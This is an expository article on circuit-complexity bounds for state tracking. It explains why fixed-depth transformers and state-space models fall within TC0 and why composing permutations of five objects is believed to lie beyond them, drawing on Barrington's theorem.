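# Circuit-complexity limits on state tracking in fixed-depth transformers and state-space models

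## What is state tracking, and how can circuits measure its difficulty?

State tracking is the task of working out the current state of a system from its starting state and a sequence of updates. Following a story in which people pass objects around requires it, as does predicting what a piece of code will print. Language models have to do both, so researchers have tried to establish which kinds of neural network can track state. Much of their work uses circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the size and shape of the logic circuits that solve them. The central results cover transformers, the design behind most large language models, and state-space models, newer designs such as S4 and Mamba that carry a memory along the sequence. With a fixed number of layers, both fall inside a class of very shallow circuits. A widely held but unproved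 conjecture implies that circuits of this class cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects.

Suppose the five objects are balls numbered 1 to 5 in a row of five positions, and each ball starts in the position matching its number. Four instructions then each swap the contents of two positions.

| Instruction | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
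| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Ball 5 ends in position 3, and ball 1 in position 5. The instructions refer to positions, so their effect on a particular ball depends on the earlier swaps. For example, the last instruction swaps positions 1 and 2, which by then hold balls 3 and 4. The order of the swaps also matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough to find a ball. If the first two swaps were made in the opposite order, the row after two steps would be 5 2 1 4 3 instead of 3 2 5 4 1.

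*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the same puzzle in several forms. In one, five people each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and trade coins in pairs. In another, a line of Python swaps two entries of a list. Anyone who can always find the odd coin after the trades can work out where all five coins went by solving the puzzle five times, with a different coin as the odd one each time.

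### The word problem

Proofs about state tracking need a formal version of the task that doesn't depend on English. Merrill and colleagues use the word problem of a finite monoid, which comes from algebra.

A monoid is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set, not necessarily a different one. The rule must be associative, so (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c), and the set must contain an identity, an element that leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. In state tracking, the elements are the possible updates, a·b means "do a, then b", and the identity is the update that changes nothing. A word is a finite sequence of elements, and the word problem is to compute the product of the elements in a word.

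The elements are updates, not states. The four swaps in the table multiply to one rearrangement, which sends whatever is in position 1 to position 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 2, 4 to 1 and 5 to 3. Applying it to the starting row gives the final row, but it can also be applied to a row that starts in any other order.

A light switch is about the simplest useful example. The set is {0, 1}, where 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for flipping the switch, and the rule is addition modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). The word 0011 evaluates to 0 because two flips return the switch to its original position. Solving this word problem means computing the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

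The light switch's updates also form a group, which is a monoid where every element has an inverse, an update that undoes it. Flipping the switch a second time undoes the first flip. Many ordinary updates have no inverse. After a program overwrites a variable with the value 2, no single update can restore the old value in every case, so overwriting gives a monoid that is not a group.

The rearrangements of five objects form a group called S₅, the symmetric group on five elements, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. Every permutation in it can be broken down into a series of swaps, so tracking swaps alone is already the full S₅ word problem. The most obvious difference from the light switch is that S₅ is not commutative, so a·b and b·a can differ, as they did when the first two swaps changed places. The property that matters, however, is whether a group is solvable, meaning that it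 can be built up from commutative groups in finitely many stages.

The word problem simplifies state tracking by supplying updates already parsed, one symbol each, whereas a language model has to extract them from prose. This doesn't weaken negative results, since a model that cannot multiply out the bare symbols also cannot do so when it has to extract them first. The restriction to finitely many states is a greater limitation, because a text such as a novel can always introduce another character. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) leaves the extension to an unlimited number of variables for future work.

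### A running state or a tree of pairs

The obvious way to solve the ball puzzle, shown in the table, is to keep a single arrangement, update it after each instruction, and discard the previous one. This takes only 7 bits of memory however long the list of swaps is, because there are only 120 possible arrangements. But each step depends on the result of the one before it, so a list of n swaps takes n steps.

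Two people can find the final row faster by working at the same time. One takes the first two swaps and works out that swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 moves the contents of position 1 to position 5, of 3 to 1, and of 5 to 3. The other works out that the last two swaps move the contents of position 1 to position 2, of 2 to 4, and of 4 to 1. Neither needs to know where any ball is. A final step combines the two results. Ball 1 goes to position 5 and stays there, and ball 3 goes to position 1 and then to position 2. Tracing the other balls in the same way gives the row 4 3 5 2 1, as before.

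With more swaps, the method becomes a tree. Each round multiplies neighbouring elements in pairs, which halves the length of the word, so a word of n swaps is reduced to one element after about log₂ n rounds. A word of 1,024 swaps takes 10 rounds, and a word of a million takes 20. The method still needs n − 1 multiplications, as many as working from left to right, but those within each round happen at the same time.

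The running-state method computes ((a·b)·c)·d and the tree computes (a·b)·(c·d). These are equal because multiplication in any monoid is associative. The elements must stay in their original order, since S₅ is not commutative. A transformer can use its layers to do the same pairing if it has enough of them.

So a task that seems to need n sequential steps may need far fewer, which makes the number of steps in the obvious method a poor measure of difficulty. A better measure is the fewest sequential steps that any method needs, and complexity theorists use circuits to measure this.

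### Circuits, depth and three classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits that reach it, and the answer comes out at the other end. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The number of inputs a gate may have also matters, and it is two in some definitions and unlimited in others.

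Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length, such as the word problem, needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Circuit size is usually required to grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Without this limit, depth would not measure difficulty, because a circuit with exponentially many gates can store every input whose answer is "yes" and compare the given input with all of them at once.

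A family could still have answers built into it, since nothing so far ties the circuit for length 100 to the circuit for length 101. A uniformity condition links the circuits by requiring one simple procedure to generate them all. Merrill and colleagues require this procedure to be a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

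A circuit's depth corresponds to its running time. If every gate takes one unit of time and there is enough hardware to run independent gates simultaneously, the delay before the answer appears is the length of the longest path through the circuit. More hardware makes a circuit wider without shortening that path. If every polynomial-size circuit family for a problem has a depth that grows with n, then the delay also grows with n for any polynomial number of processors.

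Three classes of problem matter for state tracking.

| Class | Gates | Inputs per gate | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT | any number | constant | polynomial |
| TC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT, threshold | any number | constant | polynomial |
| NC¹ | AND, OR, NOT | at most two | proportional to log n | polynomial |

A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, where k is fixed for that gate. Circuits with such gates are threshold circuits. Some papers, such as *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026), use majority gates instead. The two definitions are equivalent because adding inputs that are always 0 or always 1 turns a majority gate into a threshold gate for any k.

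With threshold gates, a constant-depth circuit can track the light switch, which means computing the parity of n bits. The circuit has one threshold gate for each k from 1 to n. Exactly k of the bits are 1 when the gate for k outputs 1 and the gate for k + 1 outputs 0. An AND gate with a NOT on one input can check this for each odd k, and a single OR gate combines the results. For the word 0011, the gates for 1 and 2 output 1 and those for 3 and 4 output 0, so exactly two bits are 1. No odd k passes the check, and the circuit outputs 0. The circuit has four levels of gates for any word length and about 2n gates in total, so parity is in TC⁰. Parity is not in AC⁰, because Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved in the early 1980s that no constant-depth, polynomial-size family of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates computes it.

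AC⁰ is thus strictly smaller than TC⁰. TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, because a small circuit of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n, can count the 1s among a threshold gate's inputs and compare the total with k. A TC⁰ circuit has a constant number of levels, so replacing all its threshold gates this way keeps the depth proportional to log n. In symbols, AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹.

Most complexity theorists believe the second inclusion is strict, but nobody has proved it, so *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* has to assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ for its upper bounds on what transformers with logarithmically growing precision can track. A fixed-size block of two-input gates can multiply two permutations in S₅, taking in 14 bits and putting out 7. Arranging n − 1 of these blocks in the tree of pairs gives a circuit of depth proportional to log n, so the word problem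 of S₅ is in NC¹. The same argument works for every finite monoid. The word problem of S₅, like that of every non-solvable finite group in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), is also NC¹-complete, meaning that it is in NC¹ and at least as hard as everything else there. It is therefore in TC⁰ if and only if TC⁰ = NC¹.

Merrill and colleagues call problems of this kind "inherently sequential". In this literature, the phrase means only that constant depth is not enough to solve them. It is a little strong, since a parallel machine could process a million updates in 20 rounds.

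### Two kinds of layer

A transformer turns each input token (a word or part of a word, or in this setting one swap) into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values at positions 1 to i. To compute the weights, the layer takes the dot product of query i with the key at each of these positions, rescales it, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The weights therefore add up to 1, and a position gets more weight when its key matches the query better.

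The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with 0, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input, and rescales vectors to keep the numbers in a manageable range. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the final position.

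Each layer of a transformer takes its input only from the layer below, so it can process all positions in parallel. This is a large part of why transformers train quickly on long texts. It also means that the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the input. In this respect, a transformer resembles a wide, shallow circuit.

State-space models go about it differently. Their basic component is a linear recurrent layer, which keeps a hidden state and updates it at every position. Merrill and colleagues write the update as

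hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the input vector at position i, hᵢ is the hidden state after reading it, and Aᵢ is the transition matrix, which determines how much of the old state is kept and how it is transformed. The layer's output is Cᵢhᵢ + Dᵢxᵢ. All four matrices may vary with the current input xᵢ or be the same at every position. The recurrence is linear because they never depend on the hidden state. An ordinary recurrent neural network (RNN) passes the state through a non-linear function at every step, whereas a state-space model applies its non-linear functions only between layers.

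This resembles the running-state method for the balls, with hᵢ as the current arrangement and xᵢ as the next swap. An ordinary RNN can follow that method, and one layer is enough for S₅. The linear version can be computed faster because matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can group the steps of the recurrence in any way instead of going through them one at a time. How much state tracking the linear layer can do depends on which transition matrices its design allows.

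### Inputs of every length

Claims about what these models can compute apply to a single model and all possible inputs. Merrill and colleagues define the word problem over sequences of arbitrary length. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, an architecture solves a word problem only if one model of that architecture gives the correct output for every word. The model's layers and learned weights stay the same as the input length n grows.

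The question is interesting only if lists can be arbitrarily long. Seven rounds of pairing cover any list of up to 128 swaps, so a fixed-depth network with enough layers for seven rounds could handle all of those lists without contradicting any theorem. A list of 129 swaps would need an eighth round, which that network lacks. For any other maximum length, one could build a deeper network or, in principle, a very large lookup table, but it too would have no guarantee beyond some length.

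If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then every fixed-depth transformer covered by the theorems gives a wrong answer on some list of swaps. The result does not establish how long that list is or how many others of the same length go wrong, and the first failure might come at a length that no user would type. In experiments, a trained model that gets every list of 50 swaps right may have learned to compose permutations, or it may have learned a method that works only up to that length, and only tests on longer lists can distinguish the two. Experimenters therefore emphasise length generalisation, which means staying accurate on inputs longer than any seen in training.

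## Why can a shallow threshold circuit imitate a fixed-depth transformer?

A transformer running on a computer is already a kind of circuit, because the hardware stores numbers as bits and calculates with logic gates. The theorems depend on how deep that circuit has to be. At each position, attention adds contributions from up to n positions. Threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth, whereas a circuit that added them one after another would get deeper as the input got longer. Almost everything else in a layer involves so few bits at a time that three levels of ordinary gates are enough.

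*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) combines these two facts into a proof that covers softmax attention, the exponential weighting that language models use. The proof assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each stored value grows only logarithmically with the input length n. The number of entries in a vector doesn't depend on n, so the vector at each position fits into c log₂ n bits, where c is a constant that depends on the model.

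### Lookup tables and long sums

A function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain its entire table of values. The circuit has one AND gate for each possible input, with NOT gates placed so that the AND gate outputs 1 only on that input. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. This takes three levels and about nᶜ gates, however complicated the function is. For example, with n = 1,024 tokens, the table for a function of two 10-bit numbers has 2²⁰ = n² rows.

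Threshold gates can add n numbers of c log₂ n bits by counting. A table would be too large, because it would need an entry for each of the nᶜⁿ possible combinations, far more than any polynomial. Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 2 and 3, or 11, 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Each threshold gate receives one wire from each right-hand bit and two from each left-hand bit, because the left-hand bit is worth 2. The number of wires carrying a 1 is then 9, which is the sum. There is one gate for every k up to 13, and it outputs 1 if at least k of its wires carry a 1. The gate for 9 therefore outputs 1 and the gate for 10 outputs 0, which identifies the total as in the parity circuit. A level of OR gates then writes the total in binary. In general, n numbers of c log₂ n bits add up to less than nᶜ⁺¹, so polynomially many gates and wires are enough.

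Adding n-bit numbers directly by counting would take about 2ⁿ wires for the leading bit, so the standard method cuts every number into blocks of about log₂ n bits and adds each block separately by counting. A block's total fits into twice as many bits as the block itself, so it overlaps only with the next block. The totals of the odd-numbered blocks therefore form one long number without overlapping, and the totals of the even-numbered blocks form another. AND, OR and NOT gates can add these two numbers in constant depth, because a carry reaches a given place exactly when some lower place produces it and every place in between passes it on.

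### One layer, step by step

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof breaks a layer into five steps. D is the constant depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

| Step | Circuit | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score a pair of positions and take the exponential | one lookup table per pair | 3 |
| Add the exponentials over all positions | threshold circuit for sums | D |
| Divide by that total and multiply by the value | one lookup table per pair | 3 |
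| Add the weighted values over all positions | threshold circuit for sums | D |
| Normalise and apply the feed-forward network | one lookup table per position | 3 |

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2D. The circuit has a separate copy of each table for each of the at most n² pairs of positions, so all the copies work in parallel. Transformers usually also run several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel in each layer. This multiplies the number of gates by a constant and adds no depth.

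The tables prove that constant depth is enough, but they don't show how the arithmetic is done and would be far too large for a real model. A vector of 4,096 entries with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. For an input of n = 1,024 tokens, a table covering every such vector would have nᶜ rows with c above 6,500. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, carries out the arithmetic directly, an approach that also works for numbers much longer than log n bits.

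The attention score for positions i and j is the dot product of a query and a key, so computing it requires multiplication and a short sum. Multiplying two binary numbers means adding shifted copies of one of them, as in long multiplication. TC⁰ circuits can add many numbers, so they can also multiply.

To compute eˣ for a score x, Chiang first writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69). Then eˣ = 2ᵏ·eʳ, and multiplying by 2ᵏ only shifts the binary point. For eʳ, the circuit uses the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, computing all the terms at once and then adding them. If x is 3, then k is 4 and r is about 0.227. The first three terms give 1.253, and multiplying by 16 gives 20.05. The true value is 20.09. The error shrinks at least geometrically with each added term, so the number of terms needed is only proportional to the number of bits wanted.

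The sum over n positions adds exponentials stored as floating-point numbers m·2ᵉ, where m is a whole number and e is the exponent. Their exact sum can need many more bits than any of them. Adding 1 to 2²⁰ gives a number with 21 significant bits, though each needs only one. Merrill and Sabharwal convert the numbers to long integers, add these exactly by the method for long numbers above, and cut the result back to the permitted length. An exponent of log n bits is at most n, so the integers have at most polynomially many bits.

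Each attention weight is one exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the circuit must be able to divide. With log precision, it can look up the result in a table. Division of long numbers is harder, and Chiang relies on a 2002 theorem by William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington, who showed that uniform constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply n numbers together. One way to divide using such products is to shift the divisor to a number y between ½ and 1, then use 1/y = 1 + (1 − y) + (1 − y)² + …. Each power is a product of many numbers, and the circuit can compute all the powers simultaneously. Each further term at least halves the error.

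The layer computes the weighted average of values by multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results, which is a second sum of n numbers. Within the layer, the proof needs threshold gates only for these two sums.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, so the only new operation is a square root, which Chiang computes with another series. Implementations add a small positive constant to the variance before taking the root. Chiang's error analysis depends on that constant, because dividing by a number arbitrarily close to 0 could magnify an error without limit.

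The two matrix multiplications in the feed-forward step consist of products and sums, and replacing negative numbers with 0 means checking each number's sign bit. Adding the layer's input to its output is a single addition.

### Stacking the layers

The output of a layer has the same form as its input, one vector of at most c log₂ n bits per position. The circuit for the next layer can therefore take its wires directly from the circuit for the last. Turning tokens and their positions into the first vectors takes one more table, so a transformer with L layers has a circuit of depth

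3 + (9 + 2D)L.

For 32 layers, the circuit's depth is 291 + 64D, regardless of input length. A longer input only makes the circuit wider. Each layer has at most polynomially many gates, so all L layers together do too. The circuit therefore has constant depth and polynomial size, which makes it a TC⁰ circuit.

The construction requires rounding at the end of each sum. If the number of bits in a layer's output vectors grew in proportion to the input length, the next layer's tables would have exponentially many rows.

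The circuits for different input lengths must also satisfy the uniformity condition. Merrill and Sabharwal pad every copy of a given block to the same size, so the procedure that generates the circuits can work out any gate's number from a few counters, such as the current layer and position. Each counter takes only about log n bits of memory. Without uniformity, TC⁰ includes even some problems that no algorithm can solve, because the answers can be built into the circuits. Requiring uniformity excludes these problems and allows the bound to be compared with ordinary classes such as P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. For example, if uniform TC⁰ differs from P, no log-precision transformer can always decide whether a grammar given in its input generates a given string.

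### From hard attention to softmax

The lookup tables go back to *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022), which studies a simplified model called hard attention. In this model, each head copies the value from the highest-scoring position, or the leftmost one if several tie. The circuit compares every pair of scores at once, uses an AND gate for each position to check that no other score is higher, and then discards all but the leftmost of the remaining positions. This involves no counting, so the circuit doesn't need threshold gates. Hard-attention transformers are therefore in AC⁰ and cannot compute parity.

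Hao and colleagues place no limit on the numbers in the vectors or on the functions applied to them. Because each head copies exactly one vector, a short record of which vectors contributed to a result can replace the result. With H heads, each layer makes the record H + 1 times as long, and after a fixed number of layers it still has only O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n). The argument fails once a head can average several vectors, because n positions have 2^n subsets and recording which subset was averaged would take n bits.

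*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) studies saturated attention, in which all positions tied for the highest score share the weight equally. A single head that gives every position the same score can determine whether a string has more 1s than 0s by comparing two averages. No AC⁰ circuit family can do this. Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on this task with strings averaging about 50 bits and tested them at average lengths up to 250. The models without positional information generalised best.

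Saturated attention is in TC⁰, but only if the numbers are suitably restricted. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith show why with a construction based on prime numbers. The i-th position contributes 1/pᵢ if its bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, where pᵢ is the i-th prime. For the word 0110, the second and third positions contribute 1/3 and 1/5, and the sum is 8/15. The denominator is divisible by 3 and 5 but not by 2 or 7, so this one number encodes the whole word. If the feed-forward step can then apply any function to that number, a one-layer transformer can solve every decision problem, including those that no computer can solve.

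The construction fails with floating-point numbers because every denominator is a power of 2, so the largest denominator serves as the common denominator, and a sum of n numbers with O(log n) bits still has O(log n) bits. The proof doesn't extend to softmax attention, because the exponential can turn a short number into a much longer one. Merrill and Sabharwal removed this obstacle by limiting every intermediate result to log precision, so the exact form of the attention function no longer matters.

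Other work then tightened the uniformity condition. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proved the uniform bound for saturated attention, which much of the literature calls average-hard attention. For softmax attention, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) replaced the log-memory procedure with a stricter requirement, DLOGTIME uniformity. This requires a procedure that answers any question about a particular gate or wire in time proportional to log n, which is barely enough to read the gate's number.

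Chiang kept the stricter condition and greatly relaxed the limit on precision. Softmax transformers remain in TC⁰ even when their numbers have polynomially many bits. Average-hard transformers remain there without rounding, provided that their weights are fractions and they have no layer normalisation. The average-hard result is compatible with the construction with primes, which also uses exact fractions and saturated attention, because the two allow different feed-forward steps. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith allow an arbitrary function there, which can decode the long number and then perform any computation on it. Chiang allows only the additions, multiplications and comparisons of an actual feed-forward network, and these are all in TC⁰.

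The remaining case is transformers with softmax attention and exact real numbers, which can be defined mathematically but not run on a computer. Chiang shows that TC⁰ circuits can imitate most of these too. Suppose the model answers "yes" with a positive number and "no" with a negative one. A TC⁰ circuit can approximate that number with an error of at most 2^(−nᵏ), for any fixed k, so it gives the same answers as the exact model unless the model's outputs come closer to 0 than that.

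### How many bits should a transformer have?

Actual hardware uses a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, for inputs of any length, which makes the model weaker. If a program starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 1 in the common 16-bit floating-point format, the total stops at 2,048. The next whole number, 2,049, needs one more significant bit than the format provides, so it is rounded back to 2,048. After that, the total stays the same however many more 1s are added.

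Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved this in 2024, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises their argument. With a fixed number of bits, a running total has only finitely many possible values. Adding a number and then rounding never reverses the order of two totals, so repeating the same additions can push the total up or down until it stops, but cannot make it cycle. Tracking a light switch requires such a cycle, from 0 to 1 and back to 0. AC⁰ circuits can simulate any machine that has finitely many states and no cycles of this kind. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), therefore gives AC⁰ as the bound for softmax transformers with constant precision.

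This bound depends on when the model rounds. If a model averages n bits exactly and then rounds once to the nearest whole number, the result shows whether most of the bits were 1s, which AC⁰ circuits cannot compute. Chiang, like several earlier authors, assumes exact sums with rounding at the end, whereas Li and colleagues argue for rounding after each addition. With exact sums, the known bound for fixed precision is weaker. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Chiang, Peter Cholak and Anand Pillay, which places a family of fixed-precision transformers inside a logic that can count but is strictly less expressive than uniform TC⁰.

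Log precision is a compromise between these extremes, and *Ceiling of a Task* describes it as the standard model in the literature. Writing down a position in an input of length n takes log₂ n bits, so 20 bits can distinguish about a million positions, or hold a count of up to about a million. But a vector with O(log n) bits cannot store an arbitrary input of n bits, so the construction with primes is impossible. Information about the whole input has to stay spread across positions.

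Log-precision transformers differ slightly from real models, whose precision does not grow with input length. Negative results still apply to real models, because a fixed-precision transformer is a special case of a log-precision one and cannot do anything the log-precision one cannot. The assumption matters more for positive results, where a construction may need more bits than a real model has.

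The theorem still holds at higher precision, but the proof can no longer use lookup tables, because a function of n bits needs a table with 2ⁿ rows. Chiang's direct arithmetic replaces them and works for any polynomial number of bits. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, once precision is logarithmic, more precision or wider vectors add no power as long as both stay polynomial. Their exact results concern transformers with blank tokens added to the input, but the upper bounds also hold without them. The proof fails beyond polynomial precision because storing one number would take more gates than a TC⁰ circuit may have.

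### Depth and the parallelism tradeoff

The result depends much more on the limit on depth. If the number of layers grew in proportion to log n, so would the depth of the simulating circuit. Threshold circuits of that depth can compute everything in NC¹, including the word problem of S₅, so the theorem would no longer rule out a transformer that solves it. Svete and colleagues show that, with blank tokens and enough precision, transformers that repeat a block of layers log n times can compute exactly what threshold circuits of that depth can. Chiang's proof for exact average-hard attention also needs a fixed number of layers for a second reason. Each layer can make the numbers about n times as long, so after L layers their length can grow like nᴸ, which is polynomial in n only if L is constant.

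The theorem also covers only one pass through the layers. Each time a model writes a token and reads it back, it starts another pass, which adds L layers to the chain of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude these extra passes from their setting.

Merrill and Sabharwal generalize from the proof, suggesting that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. TC⁰ consists of problems that a parallel machine with threshold gates can solve in constant time, and transformers fall into it because their designers wanted every position in a layer to be processed at once. Training at very large scale seems to require that much parallelism, in which case the limits would apply to any large language model, whatever its design.

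Merrill and Sabharwal describe the idea as speculative, and it is not a theorem. Part of it is nearly true by definition, since circuit depth is a measure of parallel running time. The claim that training at scale requires constant depth is doubtful, because a design with enough rounds for the tree of pairs, 20 for a million tokens, would still be highly parallel. The evidence from other designs is mixed. The state-space models S4 and Mamba look much more sequential than transformers, but a similar proof gives them the same TC⁰ bound. Merrill and Sabharwal also mention that the restriction might be a benefit if it steers training towards solutions that are easier to learn, though they have no evidence for this.

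### The bound runs in one direction

The simulation turns every fixed-depth transformer into a TC⁰ circuit, but Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether every TC⁰ circuit can be turned into a fixed-depth transformer. They prove a weaker result by constructing a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d, provided that the input includes a description of the circuit, which an ordinary input does not. Two layers evaluate each level of gates. One fetches the values that each gate needs, and the other averages them to find what fraction are 1s and compares this with the gate's threshold.

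Svete and colleagues conjecture, with good reason, that ordinary transformers without blank tokens cannot do everything in TC⁰. One attention head compares about n² pairs of positions, and the number of layers and heads is constant, so the total work is limited to some fixed power of n. TC⁰ has no fixed limit on the exponent and includes circuits with n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰ gates. The conjecture is conditional, because nobody has shown that allowing a larger polynomial number of gates always lets TC⁰ circuits solve more problems.

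Kolaitis and Sengupta call the bound essentially tight, citing results by Li and colleagues, but those results let the vectors get longer as the input does. Such a transformer is a series of models, one for each input length. For a single model with fixed weights, finding a TC⁰ circuit for a problem removes only one possible obstacle. For example, the circuit for parity shows that the theorem does not rule out a transformer that tracks a light switch, but someone still has to construct one.

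## Why is composing permutations thought to be beyond such circuits?

Parity has a TC⁰ circuit, but nobody has found one for the word problem of S₅. Such a circuit, with a simple translation step in front, could solve every problem in NC¹, so TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. This follows from David Mix Barrington's 1989 theorem, which shows how to rewrite any formula made of AND, OR and NOT as a list of permutations of five objects whose product depends only on whether the formula is true. The result surprised complexity theorists, some of whom had conjectured that a program with a constant number of states would need more than polynomially many steps even to take a majority vote.

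### Logic written in permutations

In cycle notation, (12345) is the permutation that moves the contents of position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1. It is called a 5-cycle because it moves all five objects around a single loop. In Barrington's encoding, a 5-cycle stands for "true" and the identity for "false". The word for a single variable x has one element, which is the 5-cycle if x is true and the identity if x is false.

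The word for "x AND y" has four elements. Let a = (12345) and b = (13542), with inverses a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. If both variables are true, the word is a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹. The identity replaces a and a⁻¹ if x is false, and b and b⁻¹ if y is false.

If only y is true, the product is b b⁻¹, and if only x is true, it is a a⁻¹. Both equal the identity, so the product is the identity unless x and y are both true. When both are true, it is a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹, the commutator of a and b. The table shows where each object goes in each of the four steps, from left to right.

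| Start | After a | After b | After a⁻¹ | After b⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Position 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1, so the product is (13254). This is another 5-cycle, and it can stand for "true" in the next step.

A larger formula may need "true" to be (12345) again. Renaming the positions can turn any 5-cycle into any other. Exchanging 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 turns (13254) into (12345), so making these two swaps before the word and again after it changes the product for "true" to (12345). If the formula is false, the swaps before and after cancel, and the product is still the identity. The word does not get longer, because the extra swaps can be multiplied into its first and last elements.

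NOT doesn't lengthen the word either. Given a word for x in which a⁻¹ stands for "true", multiplying its last element by a gives a word for NOT x in which a stands for "true". The product is a⁻¹a, the identity, if x is true, and a if x is false. OR can be built from AND and NOT, because "x OR y" means the same as "NOT (NOT x AND NOT y)".

Each AND or OR uses the words for its left and right sides twice each, so if neither word has more than m elements, the new one has at most 4m. A formula with d levels of AND and OR therefore becomes a word of length at most 4ᵈ. An NC¹ circuit has depth at most c log₂ n for some constant c, and copying each gate once for each wire that leaves it turns the circuit into a formula of the same depth. The resulting word has length at most n²ᶜ, which is polynomial in n. If the formula's depth grew in proportion to n, the word would be exponentially long.

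For a given input length, the translation is a fixed list of instructions such as "if bit 17 is 1, write a, otherwise write the identity". Each element of the word depends on one input bit, so a circuit can produce the whole word in constant depth. A TC⁰ circuit for S₅, if one existed, could then multiply the elements. Since a 5-cycle moves every object, checking whether object 1 is still in position 1 would give the answer. Every problem in NC¹ would therefore have a TC⁰ circuit. The tree of pairs shows that the word problem is itself in NC¹, so it is NC¹-complete.

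The proof needs a group in which taking commutators repeatedly never leaves only the identity. In a commutative group, every commutator a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹ is the identity, and in a solvable group, commutators of commutators eventually all are. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) gives the general result for monoids, which is that non-solvable ones yield complete problems for NC¹ and solvable ones yield problems in ACC⁰, a class inside TC⁰. A non-solvable permutation group needs at least five objects. The construction can be done entirely with even permutations, which are those made up of an even number of swaps, so the proof also works for A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects.

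### From circuits to transformers

Suppose some fixed-depth, log-precision transformer solved the S₅ word problem at all lengths. Threshold circuits can simulate such transformers, so the problem would have a TC⁰ circuit family, and Barrington's translation would then put all of NC¹ in TC⁰. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such transformer exists. It is enough to assume that the uniform versions of the two classes differ, which may be easier to prove than that the non-uniform versions do.

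A transformer of this kind must also fail at infinitely many input lengths. If it failed at only finitely many, a circuit family could solve the problem at every length by using lookup tables for those lengths and the transformer's circuits for the rest.

We can learn something about how common the errors are from the group structure. Take any word g₁g₂…gₙ and choose n random permutations h₁ to hₙ. Replace g₁ with g₁h₁, g₂ with h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, and so on up to hₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙhₙ. The new word is completely random, but its product is the old one times hₙ because the other inserted permutations cancel between neighbours. Joe Kilian used this scrambling in cryptography in 1988.

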